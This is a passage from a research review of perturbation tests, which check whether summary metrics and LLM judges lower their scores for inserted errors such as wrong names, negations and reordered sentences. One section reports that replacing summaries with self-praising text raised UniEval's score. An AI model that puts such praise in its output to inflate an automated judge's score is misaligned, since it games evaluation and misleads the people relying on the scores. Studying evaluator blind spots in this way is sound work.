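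Growing agreement doesn't prove that the judge and the experts respond to the same things. The largest judge's scores separate the systems more sharply than the experts' do, with an average η² of 0.40 against 0.27. The judge might be less noisy than three people, or it might be reacting to features that distinguish a system's output without making it better. Length is one such feature, and the judge's scores do track it, but removing the influence of length lowers its average η² only to 0.37. The judge's consistency scores, unlike the experts', also vary between articles by more than chance, so something about the article itself seems to affect them.

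Perturbation tests also rest on human judgement, so giving up on human ratings altogether isn't an option. Someone has to decide that a wrong name makes a summary worse and that a blank line doesn't. But that judgement is much easier to check than a rating of 4 for coherence, and it stays correct even if the raters are careless. Correlation with human ratings doesn't allow for careless raters. If the experts overlook the wrong name and an LLM judge marks the summary down for it, the judge's agreement with them falls even though the judge is right.

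## Whether older metrics notice inserted errors

Summary metrics are the baseline in tests that perturb text to lower its quality. An LLM judge that detects no more wrong names than ROUGE would not be worth its cost. Some of these metrics rank summarisation systems tolerably well, but for most of them, a wrong name barely changes the score.

### Ranking systems and scoring single summaries

Between the systems' average metric scores and their average expert ratings, Fabbri and colleagues found these values of Kendall's tau, with 11 human-written references per article:

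| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore, F-score | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share. METEOR also matches synonyms and different forms of a word. BERTScore's recall matches each word in the reference to the closest word in the summary, and its F-score combines this with matching from the summary to the reference.

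On consistency, METEOR ranks about four in five pairs of systems in the same order as the experts. The metric in the last row does just as well, although it only measures the length of the passages a system copies from the article. Systems that copy whole sentences rarely get facts wrong, so a metric can rank systems on consistency without checking any facts.

Averaging also helps. Suppose system A's summaries score 2 points higher than system B's on average, and the scores of each system's summaries have a standard deviation of 10. If the scatter is random, a single summary from A scores higher than a single summary from B only 56% of the time. When scores are averaged over 100 articles, A scores higher 92% of the time.

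SummEval shows the same contrast between system-level and summary-level correlations. In *Estimation of Summary-to-Text Inconsistency by Mismatched Embeddings*, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021) found that BERTScore's recall had a Spearman correlation with experts' consistency ratings of 0.89 between systems but only 0.16 between individual summaries. For ROUGE-3, which counts matching three-word sequences, the figures were 0.89 and 0.15. Part of the gap comes from the ratings, since most summaries have nearly the same consistency score. Still, a changed name is one error in one summary, so the lower figures are more relevant here. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) points out that a small factual change can have little effect on a metric's score when most of the words still match.

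### How far a false fact moves a score

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted up to three factual errors into each of 500 human-written summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, then scored the altered summaries against the articles. They also scored a summary of an unrelated article, which shows roughly how low each metric can go.

| Metric | Original | Up to three wrong entities | Up to three other errors | Unrelated summary |
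|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 14.33 | 13.82 | 14.38 | 5.85 |
| ROUGE-2 | 8.08 | 7.35 | 7.62 | 0.47 |
| BERTScore | 84.36 | 83.77 | 83.90 | 78.16 |
| SummaQA | 10.87 | 7.54 | 10.26 | 0.12 |

Wrong entities, such as names, lower BERTScore by 0.59 points, about a tenth of the drop for an unrelated summary. The equivalent share is 6% for ROUGE-1 and almost a third for SummaQA, as expected, since SummaQA is built on the article's names. SummaQA loses this advantage when the errors involve no entities, and ROUGE-1 even rises slightly.

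Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless count BERTScore among the metrics that work well, because its average fell with every added error and had a correlation of −1.00 with the number of errors. This correlation was computed from only a few averages and does not measure how far the score fell, so a metric that lost a thousandth of a point per error would also get −1.00. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) likewise found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell only slightly when GPT-4o replaced a few words to make each sentence of a summary false.

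Harmless edits seem to change scores at least as much as inserted errors do, so a small drop isn't enough to identify an error. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) had a language model lengthen or shorten summaries of scientific papers without changing the content. ROUGE and BERTScore changed by more than 5% of their original value, whereas the wrong entities in Gabriel and colleagues' test changed BERTScore by 0.7%. The comparison is rough because the texts differ and because Cachola and colleagues altered the reference summaries, so some of the change may come from losing a perfect match with the reference.

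ROUGE-1 tended to fall as they rebuilt a summary sentence by sentence. This result calls for caution too, because adding a reference's own sentences should only increase the overlap with it. Their finding that ROUGE-1 fell whenever they appended an off-topic sentence is easier to accept, since the extra words match nothing in the reference.

### Thirty-four templates and a human penalty

The broadest test of older metrics compares their score drops with human judgements of how bad each error is. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, examined 25 metrics on six tasks: translation, summarisation, dialogue, question generation, image captions, and turning structured data into text. They wrote 34 templates, each defining one kind of change, and used a program to apply them to human-written reference texts. Most of the templates make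 the text worse on a single criterion, such as fluency or coverage, and a few make harmless changes, such as replacing "2 hours" with "two hours".

With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, they define a metric's deviation as

deviation = (human score after − human score before) − (metric score after − metric score before)

Suppose a negation lowers the human score from 1 to 0.40 and the metric's score from 0.90 to 0.85. The changes are −0.60 and −0.05, so the deviation is −0.60 − (−0.05) = −0.55. A negative deviation means the metric's score fell too little. If a synonym leaves the human score unchanged but lowers the metric's score by 0.15, the deviation is +0.15, which means the metric's score fell too much.

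Sai and colleagues found that embedding-based metrics such as BERTScore, which compare numerical representations of texts, correlated best with human ratings. In translation, however, BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT deviated substantially from human raters when a template added a negation, changed a name or a number, or replaced a word with its opposite. MoverScore measures how far one text's representations would have to move to match the other's, and BLEURT is a BERT model trained on human ratings. Both came close to the human penalty for jumbled word order, but BERTScore did not. BERTScore rightly hardly reacted when numerals were written as words, and its score did not fall when it was given a different but equally correct reference text.

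For summarisation, most metrics' scores changed too little when a template reordered sentences, repeated sentences or phrases, or replaced nouns with ambiguous pronouns. None of the summarisation templates that Sai and colleagues list changes a name, though one turns "my brother Andy" into "my friend Andy", which is the closest. Their evidence on names therefore comes from other tasks, where there is much less surrounding text to dilute the error.

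Newer translation metrics still have trouble with names. *REBEAL* (2026) tests the reverse case, a contaminated reference, by checking whether the gap between a metric's scores with and without the reference reveals the problem. For one large metric, the gap was good at detecting copied source text but no better than chance at detecting a swapped entity.

#### What the human scores are

Sai and colleagues' human scores come from ratings of the templates, so they don't show how often people notice errors. Fifteen computer science graduates with a background in language processing gave each template a penalty from 0 to 10 for how much it would alter a sentence's meaning. The human score after the change is 1 minus the average penalty, with the penalty rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The annotators agreed fairly well. When the researchers split them into two random groups, the groups' average penalties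 had a Kendall's tau of 0.79.

The annotators knew what the error was and didn't rate altered and unaltered texts blind, so their figures describe how much an error should lower a score once someone has pointed it out. Each template also has one human score for all the texts it alters, even though a dropped word may matter much more in some sentences than in others. Sai and colleagues used SummEval for their correlations but applied the templates to summaries of personal stories.

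The deviation also depends on how much of the scale a metric uses. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, note that BERTScore typically has a narrow range and can give nonsense a score of 0.74. In Gabriel and colleagues' data, BERTScore, on a scale from 0 to 1, is only 0.062 lower for an unrelated summary than for the original. If people would take off 0.60 for an error, BERTScore would deviate by about −0.54 even if it scored the damaged summary as low as an unrelated one. The drop of 0.05 in the example above would be most of that 0.062. Sai and colleagues write that they normalised the scores to between 0 and 1, but unless this stretched the narrow range that BERTScore uses, part of its deviation reflects the scale. Dividing each drop by the metric's drop for an unrelated text would be fairer.

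### Cut-off summaries and self-praise

A simpler test, which avoids the problem of scale, is whether the average score falls at all. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, applied it to 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. They damaged the original human-written summary and compared it with ten other human-written summaries of the same article. BERTScore's precision and F-score, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L all failed the test when the researchers cut the summary short. Precision can't detect missing content because it measures only whether the remaining words have a match.

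He and colleagues also gave a summary metric a misleading cue by putting praise in the summary itself. UniEval, the specialised metric that nearly matched G-Eval on coherence, scores a summary by the probability that a language model answers "yes" to yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers replaced each summary with a text claiming "this is a really coherent and consistent summary" and adding that it was relevant. UniEval's overall score rose from 0.864 for the real summaries to 0.905, while ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126 because the praise shares few words with any reference.

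### Subtle errors in 2,000 human summaries

Vasilyev and Bohannon tested whether metrics can pick out a damaged summary without the original for comparison. They took 2,000 human-written summaries from CNN/DailyMail and made a copy of each with three errors. For each error, they hid a random word and replaced it with BERT's top prediction from the context, excluding the original word. The result usually reads smoothly. They then measured how well each metric separated the clean summaries from the damaged ones.

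The paper's own metric, ESTIME, also relies on BERT. It hides each word of the summary in turn and uses BERT to represent what the context suggests belongs there. It does the same for the article, finds the most similar position there, and counts an inconsistency if the actual words at the two positions differ. If the article's closest context has "Meadwell" where the summary has "Marshall", that should count as an inconsistency. However, the paper says that ESTIME checks only words that occur somewhere in the article, in which case it would skip "Marshall". The printed algorithm doesn't include this restriction.

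Kendall's tau between clean and damaged summaries converts easily into a success rate, counting ties as half:

| Metric | Kendall's tau | Clean summary scores better |
|---|---|---|
| ESTIME | 0.195 | 60% |
| SUPERT | 0.123 | 56% |
| BLANC, better of two versions | 0.087 | 54% |
| SummaQA, better of two versions | 0.064 | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%, so even the best metric is not much use for finding damaged summaries. The damage may still have lowered every copy's score slightly, since the pairs mix different articles and the much larger differences between articles could hide a small drop. Comparing each copy with its own original would have measured the drop, but a developer checking new summaries has no clean original to compare with.

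Some of the inserted errors may not be errors, because BERT's best alternative to a randomly chosen word will sometimes be a synonym or a harmless change of "the" to "a". Vasilyev and Bohannon report no check for this, and even a perfect metric would fall short of 100% as a result. The table omits ROUGE and BERTScore because they need a reference summary, and here the summaries under test were the references.

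### Damage in set amounts

If researchers know how badly they have damaged a text, they might be able to validate metrics without human ratings. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage. For summaries, level 0 is a paraphrase that keeps every fact. Level 1 makes details vaguer, for example by replacing a footballer's name with "the goalkeeper", and level 2 replaces minor facts with filler. Level 3 swaps the main entities, level 4 describes a different outcome, and level 5 contains no facts from the original. The text is meant to stay fluent and about the same length at every level.

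A good metric should give lower scores to more heavily damaged texts. Eigler and colleagues took seven metrics, in several versions each, and correlated their scores with the level of damage and, separately, with human judgements of real system output. They then measured how well the two resulting rankings of metrics agreed, which they call the meta-correlation. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical.

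The meta-correlation exceeded 0.9 in several question-answering set-ups. For summarisation, which was tested on RoSE, another collection of news summaries with human judgements, the result depended heavily on which model damaged the texts. With worked examples in the prompt, the meta-correlation was 0.83 for Qwen 3, 0.47 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.04 for Llama 3.3. On Llama 3.3's texts, a version of BLEURT was the best metric, with a correlation of 0.61, while the version of METEOR that agreed best with the human judgements reached only 0.30. Without human ratings, a researcher would not know which of the three models to trust.

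Even the 0.83 is weak evidence about how well metrics detect wrong names. The human judgements in RoSE record how many of the reference's facts a summary contains, and the damage levels follow the same idea, so metrics rank high on both mainly by measuring coverage. A metric can also reach a high correlation by separating paraphrases from complete inventions, even if it can't tell a paraphrase from a summary with one false name. Level 3 also changes much more than a single name. In the example that Eigler and colleagues give the models, the swap changes both football clubs and both players, and moves the collision outside the penalty box.

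Artificial errors also rarely match those that summarisation models actually make, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices. Gabriel and colleagues tested their metrics on both kinds. People labelled the errors in 250 one-sentence news summaries and 250 conversation summaries, all written by a model. BERTScore had fallen steadily with each inserted error, but its correlation with the real errors was −0.17 on the news summaries and 0.03 on the conversations. A good metric would have a strongly negative correlation. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which had sometimes risen with inserted errors in news, did no better on the real ones. Inserted errors can therefore expose a bad metric, but a metric that passes the test may still miss the errors that systems actually make.

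## Whether LLM judges notice inserted errors

An LLM judge reads the article along with the summary, so it has the information it needs to catch the change from David Meadwell to David Marshall. It may still miss the wrong name, notice it but barely lower the score, or lower the score for a quality that the name doesn't affect, such as fluency. Many studies report only an average score drop, which can't distinguish errors the judge missed from errors it penalised too lightly. If consistency scores fall by half a point on average, the judge may have taken half a point off every altered summary, or it may have taken four points off one in eight and missed the rest.

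### Eighteen kinds of damage

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues tested whether LLM judges lower the score for the criterion that an error affects. They made 18 altered versions of each of 1,000 texts: 200 news summaries, 200 summaries of chat conversations, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data tables. The judge scored every version from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, one criterion per prompt, and wrote a short analysis before each score. The researchers averaged ten samples for each score.

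Each kind of inserted error should lower the score on the criterion it targets and on any broader criterion that includes it, without changing the other scores. For example, spelling mistakes should lower the scores for grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality, but not for faithfulness to the source.

One of the original texts summarises a chat. Josh wants a tablet and can't choose a brand. Brian rates other brands above Apple and says a Samsung would be cheaper, and Josh plans to call Brian after work. In the version with wrong entities, the tablet is a smartphone, Apple becomes Sony, and Josh will call after school. Every sentence is still grammatical and the order still makes sense, so only the criteria that depend on the facts should suffer. These are GPT-3.5's average score drops over all 1,000 texts for six kinds of damage:

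| Damage | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Wrong entities | 2.11 | 1.97 | 1.91 | 2.91 | 1.77 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

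GPT-3.5 clearly detected the wrong entities, since the non-contradiction scores it gave fell by almost three points. But its fluency scores also fell by about two points, more than the 1.30 they fell when the researchers inverted the word order, which does make a text less fluent. Conflicting facts lowered grammaticality scores by nearly as much as wrong verb forms did (2.78 against 2.97). A developer who read only the grammar scores would wrongly conclude that the summariser wrote ungrammatical English.

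Other damage had almost no effect on scores, even for the criterion it targeted. Reordering the sentences lowered the coherence score by 0.15 points, and deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by 0.11.

Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 carried its coherence score over to the other criteria when one prompt asked for all of them. That can't explain Hu and colleagues' results, because each of their prompts named a single criterion. The pattern persisted even when they left the criterion blank, so they suspect that a judge applies a default standard of quality in which grammar and contradictions weigh heavily. They tried telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion, having it list the problems first, having it check its own rating, and showing it the definitions of the other criteria. None of these consistently helped much.

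They also tested GPT-4, on a fifth of the data, and Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically for scoring. Errors lowered GPT-4's scores more than GPT-3.5's. A negation lowered its overall-quality score by 1.93 points, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5, and a deleted sentence lowered it by 0.77, compared with 0.10. However, GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3.5 at keeping scores steady on criteria the errors didn't affect. It also had the higher average correlation with SummEval's experts, 0.63 against 0.52, so choosing between the two by correlation would have favored the judge that was worse at separating the criteria. Prometheus did worst both at detecting errors and at keeping unaffected scores steady.

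Even these older judges responded more strongly to inserted errors than the summary metrics did. With all scores rescaled to run from 1 to 5, wrong entities lowered GPT-4's score by 2.94 points, ROUGE's by 0.54 and BERTScore's by 0.09. BLEU, another word-matching metric, fell by 1.11, but it fell by 1.68 when a text was only rewritten in the passive voice.

#### What people checked

Forty annotators checked whether each kind of damage had the expected effect. They saw the original and the altered text side by side and chose the better one on a given criterion, or called them equal. When the annotators had detailed definitions, their most common answer matched the researchers' expectation for 94% of the 198 combinations of damage and criterion.

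The check produced 23,040 judgements, but all were on altered versions of four source texts, one from each collection, and only two of the four were summaries. The judgements support the general claim that a wrong entity doesn't harm grammar. They don't establish that GPT-4, which made most of the alterations, produced the intended error in the other 996 texts, although the researchers inspected a sample themselves. They also don't measure how often people would notice the errors without the original beside them.

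### A score for discernment

In *DHP Benchmark*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare judges without penalising any just for scoring harshly. When they replaced named entities in SummEval's reference summaries with fictional ones, all five judges they plotted gave lower scores. Llama 3's scores fell from high to moderate and GPT-4 Turbo's from moderate to much lower, so both reacted to the change, even though they scored the same text differently.

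For the summarisation part of the benchmark, they took one human-written reference for each of SummEval's 100 articles and damaged it in six ways: deleted characters, typing errors, fictional entities, grammatical errors, reordered sentences, and sentences repeated in other words. Each came in a minor and a major version. The minor version of the entity change replaces one important name, place or number, which is very close to the David Marshall example. They calculate the discernment score as follows:

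1. The judge scores the original and the damaged summaries separately on SummEval's four criteria, five times each, and the researchers average the five scores.
2. For each criterion, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares each original with its damaged version. The test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the drops outweigh the rises. It gives a p-value, the probability of so lopsided a result if the damage made no difference.
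3. Ten experts vote on which criterion each kind of damage affects most. The shares of the vote become weights, and a weighted harmonic mean combines the four p-values: p = 1 / (w₁/p₁ + w₂/p₂ + w₃/p₃ + w₄/p₄).
4. The discernment score is log(p) / log(0.05). A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of 1, the threshold for statistical significance, and a p-value of 0.0025 gives a score of 2.

Most judges averaged above 1 on the SummEval references, and GPT-4 Turbo was the strongest overall. When each judge was scored on the kind of damage it handled worst, models with fewer than 8 billion parameters did poorly, and every judge except GPT-4 Turbo fell below 1 on summaries of biomedical papers.

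The expert weights are supposed to penalize a judge that lowers the wrong score, but they do so only weakly. Suppose nine experts say that a wrong name affects consistency and one says it affects relevance. A judge that lowers only relevance might have p-values of 0.5 for consistency and 0.0001 for relevance. The combined p-value is then about 0.001 and the discernment score is 2.3, well above the threshold. A judge that correctly lowers only consistency, with the two p-values swapped, scores only a little higher, at 3.0.

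A judge can also get a high discernment score while missing most of the errors, because the Wilcoxon test in its usual form ignores pairs with no difference. A judge that lowers its score for 20 of the 100 damaged summaries and leaves the other 80 unchanged has a detection rate of 20%. The probability that all 20 differences would go the same way by chance is about one in a million, which corresponds to a discernment score above 4. A high score therefore shows that a judge reacts to a kind of damage more than chance would predict, but not that it catches the damage reliably.

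### How the scoring method changes the detection rate

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, directly counted how often LLM judges detected inserted errors. They altered answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written to general questions, and people checked the alterations. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contained an error that should lower the score and 516 contained only harmless changes, mostly paraphrases. For GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, the paper reports the share of verdicts that the alterations did not affect. The table converts this to the share they did affect.

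| Scoring method | Factual errors | Errors in long-form writing | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 33% | 27% | 17% |
| Explanation and score | 46% | 43% | 29% |
| With a rubric | 27% | 15% | 4% |
| With a named criterion and a rubric | 24% | 14% | 3% |
| Choice between two answers, with a criterion and rules | 58% | 36% | 28% |
| Score against a correct answer | 89% | 74% | 37% |

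Adding a rubric made the judge less likely to react to anything (last column), which may partly explain why it seems much worse at finding errors. The judge may have reacted less partly because the rubric methods used a three-point scale, which leaves little room to mark down a small error. Extending the scale to five points helped slightly.

When Llama 3 70B was given a correct answer to compare with, it caught 99% of the factual errors but also denied a perfect score to 87% of the harmless paraphrases. The correct answer made it stricter, but not much better at telling errors from paraphrases.

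GPT-4 Turbo detected roughly twice as many factual errors when it was given a correct answer as when it had to rely on what it already knew. Scoring a summary is closer to having a correct answer, since the article contains the right name, although the judge has to find it in a longer text. The finding that judges missed over half of the errors on average therefore probably overstates how many they would miss in summaries.

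Doddapaneni and colleagues also checked whether judges had noticed errors without lowering the score. They took altered answers that had scored as high as the originals and had GPT-3.5 search the judge's explanations for any mention of a mistake. The search found a few errors, but a large share appeared in neither the score nor the explanation, so the judges missed errors more often than they noticed them without lowering the score.

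### Harder edits and newer judges

All three of these studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their detection rates are out of date. By late 2024, swapped names were too easy for a benchmark meant to separate the leading models. In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus insert errors into summaries, but forbade them to swap a name, date or number, negate a sentence or use an antonym. These rules would have excluded the David Marshall edit. The model had to select one phrase in the summary, replace it with something subtly false, and explain the error. The one-phrase limit kept the model from rewriting the whole summary with several obvious errors, as models tended to do for older benchmarks such as SummEdits.

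The benchmark has 2,121 summaries with an inserted error and 2,120 with a harmless edit, from ten domains including news, podcasts and sales calls. The judge labels each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source and generates an explanation for any inconsistency. Because the two halves are nearly equal in size, readers can calculate the false-alarm rate from the accuracy and the detection rate. In the last column, a detected error earns a full point if the explanation is right and half a point if it is partly right.

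| Judge | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 73% | 26% | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 54% | 6% | 0.37 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71% | 67% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 56% | 14% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 43% | 5% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 87% | 80% | 0.27 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best detection rate but labels nearly every summary inconsistent. Thorat and colleagues were concerned that Gemini 2.0 Flash found fewer errors than its predecessor, and asked whether newer models are really improving. But the newer model also raised far fewer false alarms, and its accuracy was only two points lower, which suggests that it found fewer errors mainly because it was less likely to label any summary inconsistent.

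Some of the misses also reflect a failure to report errors more than an inability to detect them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations scored 0.71 when the prompt said that the summary contained an error, and 0.37 when the model had to decide whether it did. But finding an error is easier when the model is told that one exists, so the difference doesn't measure how many errors it had detected but not reported.

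Every model missed the same 60 inserted errors, which included unsupported details, wrong inferences and slight shifts of meaning. A few of these might not be errors. In a pilot study, people judged that about 7% of the precise edits by the same two models left the summary consistent, and Thorat and colleagues do not describe removing such cases from the final benchmark.

No scores for models later than Gemini 2.0 seem to have appeared, and that is a serious gap, given how much models have improved since. The best recent evidence comes from outside summarisation. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported results for seven judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim too strong. Detection varied with the kind of edit:

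| Edit | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Extending the claim to another domain | 45% |
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 45% |
| Removing the conditions of the finding | 38% |
| Adding an intensifier | 24% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | 21% |

Three people judged which edits changed the claim without knowing which sentence had been altered, so faulty perturbations are unlikely to explain these misses. Some misses may instead be errors that the judges penalised too lightly, because the researchers converted the judges' graded scores into verdicts at a cut-off, and a score that fell without crossing it counts as a miss. The results matter for summaries because a summariser that shortens "may improve" to "improves" makes the kind of error that these judges detected least often.

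Which errors are hard to detect also depends on the task. *ReFACT* (2025) asked models to locate inserted errors in scientific answers. On one measure, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.69 for negations but only 0.13 for swapped entities. In the test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, reacting strongly to wrong entities and weakly to negations. The wrong-entity version in that test changes several words at once, which may make the error easier to notice. A benchmark's overall detection rate therefore depends heavily on its mix of errors.

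### How far the score should fall

A summary with four errors should score lower than one with two, even if nobody can say exactly how many points to deduct for a wrong name. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can We Trust the Judges?* with answers to 100 questions that people had typed into Google. A language model paraphrased each correct answer and then added errors in four steps. In an answer about American Independence Day, the date of the Declaration changes to August 5, 1776, then to August 5, 1781, and by the last step Spain has replaced Britain as the colonies' ruler.

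Six open-weight judges compared each version with the correct answer. The Pearson correlation between the number of steps and the score ranged from −0.62 to −0.74, where −1 would be perfect. Scores fell as errors accumulated, but unevenly. A method that splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one did better, at −0.87 with GPT-4o-mini.

The advantage seems to come from the procedure. Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.74 as an ordinary judge and −0.83 when it only split the answer into claims, which a smaller model then checked. The test favours this approach because the researchers created the errors fact by fact. Still, there is good reason to count claims instead of asking for a single number if the consistency score should fall in proportion to the errors.

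LLM judges sometimes deduct fewer points for more damage. *What is Good?* (2026) had two reasoning models score degraded literary passages. One of them, QwQ, deducted 4.5 points for damage to the author's voice but 3.8 points when the passages had several kinds of damage combined. With so few passages this may be chance, but users can easily check whether their own judges do the same.

A small drop in a judge's score doesn't always mean the judge missed an error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) gave a Llama model misleading evidence, and its accuracy in English fell from 80% to 17%. The score a DeepSeek judge gave the model's reasoning fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. The paper suggests that the judge may have overlooked subtle flaws in the reasoning. But a model that reasons carefully from false evidence to a false conclusion may still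 deserve most of its marks for reasoning.

### Whether newer judges still confuse criteria

Later studies still find that judges confuse criteria, though none repeats the test of 18 kinds of damage on current models. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judges tend to give similar scores on all criteria even when a text is clearly weaker on some, and that rating each criterion separately helps. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate ratings as its main method for this reason. Separate rating is sensible but does not always prevent the confusion, since Hu and colleagues' judges rated each criterion separately and still lowered fluency scores when a text contained a wrong entity.

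*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion instead of changing the text. A response that passes a test for including something should fail a test for leaving it out. On 1,000 medical conversations, the verdict reversed in only 17% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32% for Llama's. This fits the idea that judges fall back on a general sense of quality. However, a small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not be exact opposites, and a poor response can fail both versions.

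People also let a general impression influence separate scores, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring as the correlation between criteria that remains after accounting for real differences between essays. The average for 12 LLM judges was 0.26, about the same as for the human raters with the stronger halo effect. But the comparison depends heavily on calibration. The figures for the same human raters rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 when the researchers calibrated people and judges together. The comparison therefore gives no good reason to think that LLM judges have a much stronger halo effect than people, at least on essays.

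The confusion also appears in judges' explanations. Thorat and colleagues examined 350 faulty explanations of inserted errors. In 15% of them, the judge cited an omission from the summary, which is a matter of relevance, although the prompt asked about factual consistency. In another 45%, it pointed to a part of the text unrelated to the error. A judge that lowers its consistency score for either reason is credited with detecting an error it never found, and readers can't tell this from the scores alone.

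### Errors in newspaper text

GPT-5.4 did badly at finding errors inserted into Japanese news articles in a June 2026 study by researchers at Nikkei, the newspaper publisher. For *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 published corrections by type, then wrote programs that insert similar errors into other articles. For example, the programs change names, dates, units or the number of digits in a figure, or replace a word with its opposite. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 six examples and asked it to mark the exact words that were wrong.

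Of the words it marked, 79% were inserted errors, but it found only 39% of the errors, which gives an F1 of 52%.

This result doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 would miss most errors in a summary, because a judge of summaries has the source article, whereas GPT-5.4 had only the altered text and its own knowledge. A reader who saw the Queen's Guard summary without the article could not know that David Marshall was the wrong name. Iwamoto and colleagues found that most of their inserted errors required knowledge of the world to detect, and that GPT-5.4 did best on errors that could be detected from the surrounding text. A judge can also correctly lower its score without being able to identify the exact word that is wrong. The result is more relevant to people who use an LLM to check text without giving it a source.

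GPT-5.4's F1 was only 17% on 147 errors that Nikkei had printed and later corrected. This is probably partly because the reporter and editors had already missed these errors, which would make them harder to notice than errors that a program inserts at random.

### Whether inserted errors resemble real ones

The drop from 52% to 17%, like Gabriel and colleagues' results for BERTScore, raises the question of whether any test with inserted errors predicts performance on real errors.

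People and language models tend to make different kinds of errors. Wrong Japanese characters with the same pronunciation, wrong numbers of digits and wrong units made up 49 of Nikkei's 234 corrections. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one such case among 620 false answers from two collections of language-model errors. Newspaper corrections are therefore a poor guide to the mistakes in machine summaries, and inserting typical human slips wouldn't test a judge of those summaries very well.

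The problem remains when a language model writes the errors. A model asked to insert an error changes a correct sentence to make it false, whereas a summariser makes an error because the false wording was likely given the article. A judge built on a similar model may find that wording plausible too. Gharsallah and colleagues note that people wrote every error in BUMP, a set of 889 altered news summaries, because model-written errors differed systematically from human-written ones.

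Gharsallah and colleagues compared their model-written errors with errors written by an expert. Two evaluators compared 80 pairs of altered answers without knowing who had written which, and 82.5% of the comparisons ended in a tie or mixed preferences. This is some evidence that a model can insert errors of a given severity as well as an expert can, though the evaluators' preferences barely agreed beyond chance. The study didn't test whether either kind of error is realistic, because the expert also wrote errors on request and the evaluators judged only how well each answer fitted the intended severity.

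*FACTWASH* (2026) compares how well a judge detects artificial and real cases of one error, in which an AI system that stores notes about a conversation records a user's hearsay as fact. A Claude judge did well on phrasings that the researchers had designed to be difficult, but it missed 14 of the 20 notes from a real system that a person had flagged as misleading. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Sonnet 5 narrowed the gap between the two sets but did not close it.

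Twenty cases from one system and one labeller are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and a different prompt might detect more errors. But the judge's explanations suggest why it missed them. It correctly identified that the notes kept the "core fact" but overlooked the lost attribution. The doubtful source was conspicuous in the artificial cases but absent from the real notes.

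## Whether human raters notice the same errors

Most studies that insert errors into text test only LLM judges or metrics, so we can't tell whether a judge that catches 70% of the errors does better or worse than a person would. Results vary widely among the few studies that include human raters, depending mainly on what the raters could see and how much time they had.

### How SummEdits tests people and models

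Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, wanted a set of summaries with errors that people could label quickly and consistently. They built SummEdits in three steps:

1. An annotator reads a document and a summary of it, and rejects the summary if it contains a factual error or an awkward sentence. Only 58% of the summaries passed.
2. GPT-3.5 writes many slightly edited versions of each summary that passed. Some edits change only the wording, while others change a fact.
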